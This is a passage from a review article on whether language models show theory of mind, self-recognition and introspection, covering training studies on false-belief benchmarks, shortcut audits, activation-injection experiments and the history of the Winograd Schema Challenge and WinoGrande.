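| ToMATO | ToMATO, rewritten | 68.0% | 73.8% | 85.3% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The rewritten stories are the best evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something about the content. GPT-5 changed as few words as possible to make a different answer correct, for example turning "like" into "dislike". A model relying on the general look of a story would tend to repeat its old answer. The two OpenToM scores for reinforcement learning imply that, of the stories the model originally answered correctly, it answered at least 79% correctly after the change. The minimum for supervised fine-tuning is 59%.

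Reasoning seems to have mattered too. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning but told the model to answer immediately, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, about ten points lower. In another experiment, a model trained only on first-order OpenToM questions improved from 45.7% to 74.3% on second-order ones. With supervised fine-tuning instead, the model reached 65.3%.

Transfer to other datasets was modest. Training on OpenToM raised the model's ToMATO score by 2.9 points, whereas training on ToMATO itself raised it by 22.5. The model's ExploreToM score rose more, by nine points, but ExploreToM is one of the flagged datasets. Many of its questions can be answered by naming a room, so some of that gain could come from more careful reading rather than better tracking of beliefs.

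"Clean" also means only that a dataset passed this audit. The audit can miss a rule that the language model doesn't propose. It can also miss weak cues that a trained network could combine, none of which would raise the score by 20 points alone. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered shortcuts may remain.

The design of *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason for concern. Its stories follow a fixed plot in which one character moves an object and another may or may not notice. Xu and colleagues removed obvious verbal clues, but to avoid ambiguity they made every story mention whether the second character saw the move. A model that learns to find this sentence can answer many of the location questions. Xu and colleagues had already fine-tuned an older model to near-perfect accuracy on the simplest of these. Questions about a character's attitude are harder to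 answer this way, because the model also has to consider what the character likes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the attitude questions from 36% to 76%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 65%.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Sarangi and Salam say that small models do not learn a general theory of mind through reinforcement learning, while Zhong and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can teach one if the data is free of shortcuts. Both used the same model, so its size can't explain why their conclusions differ. Their results are compatible, however. Sarangi and Salam trained on data with shortcuts and found no transfer to OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues found that training on such data could even reduce performance on another dataset, and they got better results from data that passed their audit.

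The two studies differed in more than data quality. Zhong and colleagues used about 2,800 questions from OpenToM, three times as many as Sarangi and Salam took from any one dataset. Their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was 40 times as high. The shortcut explanation is plausible but remains unproven, because neither team trained models on equal amounts of clean and flawed data with the same settings and then compared them on a third dataset.

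It is also weakest for FANToM, where Sarangi and Salam saw the biggest gain. The rules Zhong and colleagues list for FANToM cover questions about facts and about whether someone knows them, but Sarangi and Salam trained mainly on false-belief questions. Their model may therefore have learned a different pattern that nobody has described.

Both conclusions are also too broad. Results from a single model with seven billion parameters can't show what small models in general are unable to learn, and a gain of 2.9 points on one clean dataset is weak evidence of a general theory of mind.

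### Other models and later attempts

An earlier study, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions from ExploreToM and in the style of HiToM. On ToMi, which the models hadn't practised, the standard 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.7% to 74.0% with reinforcement learning and to 80.9% with supervised fine-tuning. But naming the last or the first container in the story works on both ExploreToM and ToMi, so a model that had learned only this rule would appear to transfer its training to ToMi.

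Lu and colleagues were also suspicious, because their smallest model went from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, and the models with three billion parameters or fewer wrote less reasoning as they improved. One model's answers became 88% shorter while its HiToM score nearly doubled. Supervised fine-tuning, which involved no written reasoning, did about as well as reinforcement learning, though it reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to pass these tests without simulating anyone's mental states.

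When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini reasoning written by one of the larger models, with the final conclusions removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. With reasoning from a three-billion-parameter model, it rose to 55.8%. This suggests that a model's size affects how it passes the test more than whether it passes, although reasoning that helps another model may still follow a shortcut.

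Later work has not settled how easily models learn even the shortcuts. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HiToM with ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 46.1%, compared with about 83% in both 2025 studies. Less training may partly explain the gap, since Oh and colleagues went through 720 HiToM questions twice, while Sarangi and Salam trained for ten rounds on 900. The model evidently didn't find a rule that answers 95% of the questions, so the existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a particular model used it.

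The best evidence of broad transfer comes from *Social-R1* by Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026). They had experts write 800 difficult questions designed to defeat shortcuts, trained newer Qwen models on 700 of them, and tested the models on six other datasets. When rewarded only for correct answers, a model with eight billion parameters improved on all six. Some gains were tiny and others were large, such as the rise from 61.8% to 94.3% on SimpleToM, a set of questions about what characters know and what they will do as a result. A four-billion-parameter model trained the same way improved on three datasets and got worse on the other three, including HiToM.

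When Wu and colleagues also rewarded good intermediate reasoning, as judged by other language models, models of both sizes improved on all six. This fits the idea that rewarding answers alone gives small models too much room to find shortcuts. But the judges were capable models, so the training also passed on some of their knowledge of how to reason about people.

### When a trained pass is evidence

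A high score on the dataset a model was trained on is very weak evidence of theory of mind, even when the questions are new. A high score on a different dataset is better evidence, but only if the shortcuts in the training data fail there. Researchers can easily check this by running the known shortcuts on both datasets. If a shortcut scores well on both, as naming the last container does on ExploreToM and ToMi, then a model's success on the second dataset adds little evidence.

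Another good test is to keep the story but change the question, because someone who has followed what each character knows can answer in several formats. Changing a crucial detail while keeping nearly all the wording, as Zhong and colleagues did, is also a good test.

None of these studies has the control that the monkey experiments suggested, a model that gets the same amount of practice on similar stories but with a task that doesn't require tracking beliefs, such as saying where objects really are. If that model improved as much on new false-belief tests as the models trained on theory-of-mind tests, the gain would come from better reading or from practice at answering questions. Researchers should also report which abilities a model loses during training, since a system that can no longer do arithmetic has become more like one built only to pass the test.

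Looking inside the model can also help. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced a larger Qwen model's false-belief answers partly to components that detect any mismatch between a representation and the world, such as when a photograph is out of date. A trained model could pass by getting better at detecting these mismatches without learning anything specific to minds.

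All these tests also measure only how well a model answers questions about other people. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many openly available models are good at predicting what a partner will do but struggle to adapt their own behaviour to that partner, even when the partner follows a very simple strategy. The evidence that a model had learned theory of mind from stories would be much stronger if the model also became better at working with someone who had missed part of what happened.

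## General models given the same tests

The models in those experiments were trained on theory-of-mind questions. By then, researchers had spent two years arguing about models not trained specifically for such tests, although those models' training data probably included many stories like Sally and Anne's.

### The dispute over false belief

The argument began when Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 classic false-belief tasks to a series of language models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40%, which is typical of children aged three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, like six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved 93%, like nine-year-olds, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

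Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reused Kosinski's stories with small changes. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly continued that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. Each of Ullman's changes took away her reason for believing this, but the model's answer hardly moved:

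| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 did just as badly on a version of the Sally-Anne story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. The model may have learned that people in these stories look in the wrong place.

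The model sometimes answered correctly. When the story about the transparent bag continued "She loves eating", it favoured popcorn. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported chocolate here too, because the prompt contained an extra space. An extra space shouldn't change the answer of a model that is working out what Sam believes.

Kosinski had argued that either the tests are valid and the models have a theory of mind, or the tests need rethinking. Ullman disagreed, arguing that we can trust a test for children and still doubt it for machines, because we know something about how each might arrive at the answer. In terms of the earlier odds, a child without a theory of mind is much less likely to pass than a model without one. Ullman also argued that a telling failure should outweigh many successes. If a program answers 100 simple multiplication questions but fails at 213 × 261, it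 has probably memorised the answers.

This argument depends on why the model fails. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference is partly about transparent materials and partly about minds, so the finding narrows down the failure but does not entirely excuse it.

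Kosinski's later version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), was much stricter. To prevent memorisation, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed copy of all four. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve a task. A model that guessed between two answers would solve about one task in 256, and one that always expected a false belief would solve none. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks, but GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. Ullman was therefore largely right about GPT-3.5, but the simple rule suggested by the cat story can't explain GPT-4's score. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang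 and colleagues (2025) still wanted more controls for associative learning, like those researchers use with animals.

Ullman had assumed that the changes wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared language models with 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, the models and the people made almost no mistakes. The GPT models did poorly on altered stories like Ullman's, but 757 people given these stories failed half of them. A failure on an altered story therefore can't by itself show that a system lacks a theory of mind, since both people and models may have relied on the familiar plot or overlooked what transparency implies.

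The same study has an example of a misleading score. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when Strachan's group asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked which was more likely, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. It had been too cautious to commit to an answer, the sort of gap between competence and performance that Firestone described. LLaMA2-70B, a weaker model, beat the human participants on the original question, whose correct answer is always "no". Further tests suggested that it was simply inclined to say that people don't know things.

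### Harder stories and a look inside

Results on harder stories differ widely. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 outperformed people on sixth-order questions, which nest six mental states inside one another. Sahin and colleagues cite scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B on false-belief stories that a search program selected because they were difficult for models. Those scores show how badly a model can do, but they aren't typical. They would be more informative if people had been tested on the same stories.

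Sahin and colleagues studied a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and found mismatch detectors that give some idea of how a model passes the standard stories. They ran the model on pairs of closely matched prompts and copied the output of one attention head, a small component that moves information between words, from one run into the other. If the answer changed, that head influenced it. Heads in the middle layers signalled whether a character's belief differed from reality. Later heads used the signal to retrieve either the old location or the current one.

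The same middle heads also responded to outdated photographs and to computer code. In Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list does not. Sahin's group measured how the heads' output differed between outdated and accurate photographs, and added this difference while the model was answering a question about a belief. The added difference pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than the difference measured on beliefs did. The overlap between tasks was only partial, since the difference measured on beliefs had about a third as much effect on code as the difference measured on code.

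In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The model seems to rely more on a general mechanism, although Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that it also does something specific to beliefs. Using this mechanism is better than naming the last container mentioned, because it tracks the distinction the test is about. But it doesn't require any notion of a mind, so passing the Sally-Anne test is weaker evidence of theory of mind in this model than in a child. The researchers found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2, but neither model is among the most capable.

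### Acting on what someone else knows

A model can answer a question about Sally's belief and still fail to take that belief into account when deciding what to do. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested this with a game in which two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word suits the first player's profession, another suits the second's, a third loosely suits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either.

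Suppose one player is a baker, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "flour", "scalpel", "gloves" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "gloves". If only the baker knows, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of baking and the baker can adapt. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expected both to choose "time". In every version, the instructions told both players whether each knew the other's profession.

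Fourteen models played 90 games each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. When only one knew, most of the other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew, most models coordinated in only about 10% to 30% of games, even when prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Without that instruction, nearly all of them failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

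The middle condition is the most informative. A surgeon who ignores the partner will still pick "scalpel", so success depends on the baker, and most failures came from that player choosing "flour" or "gloves". The model acts as if its partner shared its knowledge, much like a child who says that Sally will look in the box. The condition in which neither player knows is less clear, because the surgeon could reasonably suspect from the word "flour" that the partner is a baker and choose "gloves". Rocca and colleagues based the expected words on what a rational player would do, so a low score doesn't show that people would do better.

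Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because it had written the scenarios, which may have made it easier to guess which word was meant to suit both professions. Even so, the weaker models' difficulties agree with the earlier finding that openly available models can often predict what a partner will do but fail to adapt to it. GPT-4o-mini had similar trouble in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), where it rarely chose actions that fitted what someone in a simulated setting had said. So for most models, a good score on false-belief questions is poor evidence that they can use another's beliefs, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a general model can, at least in a simple game.

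### Recognising one's own writing

The mirror robots identified themselves by movement. A language model has no body, so researchers have asked whether it can recognise its own text. They disagree, largely because they test this in different ways.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed a model two summaries of a news article, one of which it had written, and asked it to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people but not from those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models saw one summary at a time, accuracy fell, and GPT-4 denied having written almost any of them, including its own.

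The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of the task, and both exceeded 90% accuracy. Training on one collection of news articles also improved performance on another. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them when asked which was best. Panickssery and colleagues used "self" only to mean that the same model had produced the text, and did not claim that the models have any notion of themselves.

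*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) used a test similar to the security questions that banks ask. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognise their own answers, such as a request to invent a creature with three unusual powers. All ten answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

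When Davidson's group asked models to identify their own answers, the models seemed to pick the best answer instead. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could tell them apart but tended to choose Opus's as its own. Weaker models generally claimed stronger models' answers, and the pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred. The order of the answers also mattered. Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first answer and Opus the last, while Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured neither when there were two answers but tended to choose the last when there were more.

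A preference for good writing could also explain much of Panickssery's result. GPT-4 was the strongest model in that study, so the better summary would often have been its own.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a single text instead of two to compare, and asked which of the ten had written it. The models answered correctly about 10% to 11% of the time, hardly better than guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning associated both families with high quality, so the preference for better writing appears here too.

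Bai's task also requires a model to identify its own name. GPT-5 once dismissed the option "gpt-5" because the model "isn't released yet, so that's not real". A model could recognise its own style perfectly and still fail for this reason. In a simpler yes-or-no version, GPT-5 cited uncertainty as a reason for not claiming a text, much like GPT-4's caution about Lisa and the curtains. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most models did worse.

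*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tried to explain the disagreement by varying the test's format across as many as 21 models. Accuracy was typically higher when a model compared two texts than when it judged one. It was lower when the texts were presented as the model's own earlier replies than when they were in a user's message, perhaps because all the replies looked like the model's own work. Results also differed between summaries, conversation, code and questions about safety.

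Quality mattered in every format. St. Amand and colleagues measured it by each model's rating in a public contest where people vote for the better of two replies. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly against much weaker rivals but did worse than chance against stronger ones. A statistical fit estimated that 21 of 23 model configurations would score above 50% against equally rated rivals when comparing two texts in a user's message, 17 of them clearly so. St. Amand's group took this as a sign that recognition involves more than quality. But equal ratings only mean that people like two models equally, so a model that prefers its own style would also score above 50% without recognising anything.

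When the group fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text in one format, the models generally improved in other formats too, so they had learned more than a trick for one kind of prompt. Two of the three also tended to rank their own answers higher when judging a standard set of replies. The group also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text written by a different model, Qwen 3.0 30B. GPT-OSS then moved Qwen's answers up by more than one place in its rankings. The models had therefore learned to treat a particular style as their own, and that style could be another model's.

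*The AI in the Mirror* has a promising title, but it tests something different. Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game in which each receives ten points a round and decides how many to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally:

payoff = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions / 2

Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player, so keeping everything is the safest choice. But if both players contribute all ten points, each ends up with 16. Some models were told only that they were playing another AI agent, and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies, the models told they were playing themselves were actually playing a different model. GPT-4o, for example, played Claude Sonnet 4.

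The false statement still changed how they played. When GPT-4o was told it was playing itself, it contributed about 2.3 points less per round if the instructions asked both players to prioritise collective welfare, and about 3 points more if they asked both to be selfish. These differences shrank to about 0.5 and 0.1 points after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round. In a third study the models did play copies of themselves, but the experimenters again varied only what they told the models. These results show that a name can influence a model's choices, but not that the model can recognise a copy of itself.

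Alavi and colleagues, whose image networks sorted "self" from "foreign" features, also reported that five chatbots could recognise their own answers. Given the studies by Davidson, Bai and St. Amand, a claim like this needs controls for answer quality and for which models provided the alternative answers.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A model doesn't need special access to itself to recognise its own text, because anyone with enough samples could learn to identify its style. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) designed a test whose answer is not in any text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested several of the company's Claude models.

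A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer before producing each word. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer when the model received the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

*v*<sub>dust</sub> = *a*<sub>dust</sub> − average of *a*<sub>other words</sub>

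Lindsey then gave the model an unrelated prompt and added the pattern to its activations there:

new activations = ordinary activations + *s* × *v*<sub>dust</sub>

The number *s* sets the strength. The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could insert thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the concept, identify the concept correctly, and remain coherent. The order matters because a model that has already started talking about dust could infer the insertion from its own words.

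Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey inserted nothing, none of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still well below 20%.

To test whether the insertion merely made the models more likely to agree, Lindsey inserted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The models didn't say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the insertion made Opus 4.1 inclined to talk about dust, so that it claimed to detect a thought just to mention it. The detection rate was still 18% when Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

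Most trials failed, some in odd ways. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had clearly affected its answer. When the insertion was too strong, the concept took over the model's answer or the answer became nonsense. In successful trials, the model often described the thought as intrusive or artificial, but Lindsey warned that it may have made up such details.

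This test comes closer to measuring a capacity than a test of recognising one's own style does, because the experimenter changes the model's internal state and checks whether the report changes with it. A preference for good writing can't help the model pass, and memorised answers can't either, since the prompt is the same whichever concept Lindsey inserts. Lindsey set four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. The model must also register the state as a state, instead of just producing the word for the inserted concept. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

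Another of Lindsey's experiments gives some evidence of transfer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations. This behaviour was most sensitive to a different layer than detecting inserted thoughts was, so "introspection" may be a name for several narrow mechanisms.

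Other researchers have since found the effect in openly available models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts and found no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. The models often detected an insertion but named the wrong concept, often apples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise cites evidence that detecting an insertion and identifying it are separate processes. Detection might require only recognizing that something is unusual, which is a much more limited ability than knowing what one is thinking about.

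The success rate also depends on the later stages of training. Lindsey found that models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. But the later stages can also hide the ability. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a team that suppressed the internal signals behind a model's refusals and saw detection rise from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The 20% figure is therefore unlikely to be a fixed limit on what such models can detect.

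### Whether the narrow machines predicted any of this

ToMnet came closest to anticipating how general models would do. Its success suggested that language models trained to predict text could pass false-belief stories, and they later did, but it was a poor guide to where they would fail. ToMnet predicted that agents would react to changes they could see, whereas GPT-3.5 failed to account for what people could see through transparent containers. Agents in ToMnet's grid couldn't talk, so its results couldn't show how models would handle hearsay. When Ullman had Mark phone John to say that he was going to move the cat, GPT-3.5 still gave a 97% probability to John thinking it was in the basket. ToMnet also never had to act on its predictions, so its results couldn't have revealed the difficulty that most models had in Rocca's word game.

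The mirror robots were even less help in predicting how language models would perform. A robot that recognises itself by matching movements makes mistakes when something copies it too well, whereas a language model makes mistakes when another model writes better than it does. The nearest parallel to Lindsey's "bread" experiment is a robot comparing the movement it expected with the one it saw, but the resemblance is loose and nobody had used it to forecast the result. The NAO robot worked out which pill it had been given by hearing its own voice. Lindsey's criteria exclude that kind of inference from one's own output, so the robot's success was no reason to expect that a language model could detect a concept in its activations.

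## Common sense and the Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge allows a closer comparison between specialised and general systems than the robots did, because both kinds of system took the same test. For most of a decade, no program did well on it. In 2019, language models with extra training for the test scored above 90%, and in 2020 a general model without that training scored within two points of them.

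### Why the twins were supposed to resist tricks

Levesque took the idea from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the first, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. The second changes "feared" to "advocated", which leads readers to take "they" to mean the demonstrators.

A clue that both twins share, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, gives the right answer for one twin and the wrong answer for the other. The test uses one twin from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that relied on such clues would average 50%, the same as guessing.

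The changed word also should not give the answer away. In a schema by Levesque and colleagues, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received", two words that occur in similar contexts. They called such items "Google-proof", because a large collection of text probably wouldn't help unless it contained the answers. They argued that a program could do better than guessing only by working out what was going on in the sentence.

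The format still allows the changed word to be associated with one of the candidates, so schema writers have to notice and avoid such associations. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that simple statistics can answer 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection. In one of them, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. A Google search gave 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for moving out of "his new house".

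In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would look for "clever tricks" that solved this narrow problem without any understanding of language. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan built one of the first systems to do much better than chance while he was a graduate student.

### From 58% to 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Good schemas were so hard to write that the organisers used 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, such as children's books, as a qualifying round. Six systems entered. The best, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, answered 35 of the 60 problems correctly (58%), while guessing between two candidates would get about 30 right. According to Levesque and colleagues, this score was too low for a prize or a second round. Most of the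 other entrants had supplied only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones.

Another hand-built system relied heavily on its designer's work. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when the designer analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences.

Language models removed the need for this preparation. A researcher can replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and see which sentence the model finds more probable. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, improved on this by fine-tuning BERT, a Google model that had learned to fill in words hidden from a text. They hid the pronoun and trained the model to reduce

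loss = −log P(right | sentence) + α × max(0, log P(wrong | sentence) − log P(right | sentence) + β)

The loss falls as the model gives the right candidate a higher probability. The term multiplied by α adds a penalty unless the log-probability of the right candidate exceeds that of the wrong one by at least β.

The training data came from two sources. Undergraduates had written about 1,300 pronoun problems for an earlier project, under looser rules than Levesque's. Kocijan's group also made 2.4 million examples by finding Wikipedia sentences that used the same noun twice and hiding the second one.

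Later that year, in *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, on a new collection of about 44,000 problems written by online workers. The table shows accuracy on the 273 original sentences.

| Model | Extra training for pronoun problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| BERT | None | 61.9% |
| BERT | Wikipedia sentences | 61.9% |
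| BERT | Students' problems | 71.4% |
| BERT | Wikipedia sentences, then students' problems | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | Students' problems | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

People score between 92% and 97% in most studies. Fine-tuning added about ten points to BERT's score, nearly all of it from the students' problems. But the size of the gain depends on how researchers test the untuned model. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reports a rise from 52.0% to 68.1% for the same size of BERT.

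Some of the gain came from learning how the test works. When Kocijan's group trained BERT on half of the students' problems, it scored 70.3% if that half was made up of complete pairs of twins and 66.3% if it had only one twin from each pair. Twins presumably teach a model to focus on the changed word, which helps on this test but isn't knowledge about trophies or town councils.

### Filtering out the easy items

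Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that people who write many problems unconsciously repeat themselves, leaving patterns that a model can exploit. So after other workers had checked the problems, the researchers used an algorithm to remove the easy ones.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 problems, discarded those problems, and used the model to turn each remaining problem into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and had them predict the answers to the other problems. Any problem that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time was a candidate for removal. The algorithm removed up to 500 candidates at a time and repeated the process until few were left, which reduced the dataset to about 12,300 problems.

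One of the rejected pairs was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". The sentence is positive about the balls and negative about the blocks, so a program can work out what "them" refers to just by matching the tone of the changed word.

On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to RoBERTa, because the filter had removed problems that RoBERTa's representations made easy, possibly including some it would have solved for good reasons. RoBERTa also needed those easier problems in training to do well on the harder ones. It did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered training problems alone, but scored 74.7% when trained on about 10,200 unfiltered ones.

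Kocijan and Davis's group found that more than half of the filtered problems no longer had a twin, and that some were badly written or could still be solved by association. By 2021 another fine-tuned model had scored 91.3%.

### Scoring both twins

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed a stricter way to score the test, which gives a model credit for a pair only if it gets both twins right:

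pair score = min(score on one twin, score on the other)

One of the original schemas shows why paired scoring matters. In one sentence, a large ball crashed right through a table because "it" was made of steel. In the other, "it" was made of styrofoam. "It" refers to the ball in the first sentence and the table in the second, since the harder thing breaks the softer one. A program that ignores the crash and picks the object it has more often seen described with each material might choose the ball both times, because "steel ball" and "styrofoam ball" are both familiar phrases. If the test includes only the steel sentence, the program gets full marks, and its answer is the same as that of a person who thought about the collision. Paired scoring gives the program no credit because it gets the styrofoam sentence wrong.

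Paired scoring doesn't catch every association. Levesque's group rejected a schema in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". A program that links racecars with speed and school buses with slowness would get both versions right.

Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls that make the sentences impossible to answer properly. In one, they deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other, they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Any score clearly above chance would suggest a shortcut or a memorised item. They tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande:

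| Test | Single sentences | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Original schemas | 90% | 79% |
| Original schemas, candidates deleted | 61% | 40% |
| Original schemas, pronoun's part only | 65% | 34% |
| WinoGrande pairs | 71% | 58% |
| WinoGrande pairs, candidates deleted | 53% | 31% |
| WinoGrande pairs, pronoun's part only | 53% | 22% |

The controls show that the original schemas contain usable clues, even though experts wrote them. The model got both versions of the trophy sentence right under both controls, perhaps because it had memorised this famous example. But shortcuts that remain in the damaged sentences explain only part of its success, since it solved 79% of the intact pairs and at most 40% of the damaged ones.

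The drop from 90% to 79% is about what random mistakes would produce, since a model that erred at random on 10% of sentences would get both twins right about 80% of the time. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Of the 136 original pairs, the model got both twins right in 108 and exactly one right in the other 28, which means it chose the same candidate for both twins in those 28 pairs. Every mistake was therefore a failure to change its answer when the word changed.

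Elazar and colleagues also tested how much the models had learned before fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer and hid the word that differs between the paired sentences, so that the model had to decide whether "the trophy is too" should end with "large" or "small". On the original schemas, untuned RoBERTa got 74% of sentences and 48% of pairs right, while ALBERT, a related model, got 79% and 58%. On WinoGrande, no model got more than 21% of pairs right, which is below chance. ALBERT's scores there imply that it chose the same word for both sentences in about three-quarters of pairs, compared with half for guessing.

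Their conclusion that untuned models perform randomly, and that most of the apparent progress came from fine-tuning, is too strong. It relies on the WinoGrande results, and the filter had selected those problems to be hard for RoBERTa. Even on the original schemas without obvious associations, untuned ALBERT got 55% of pairs right, more than twice what guessing would give. Fine-tuning added a lot to what the models could already do.

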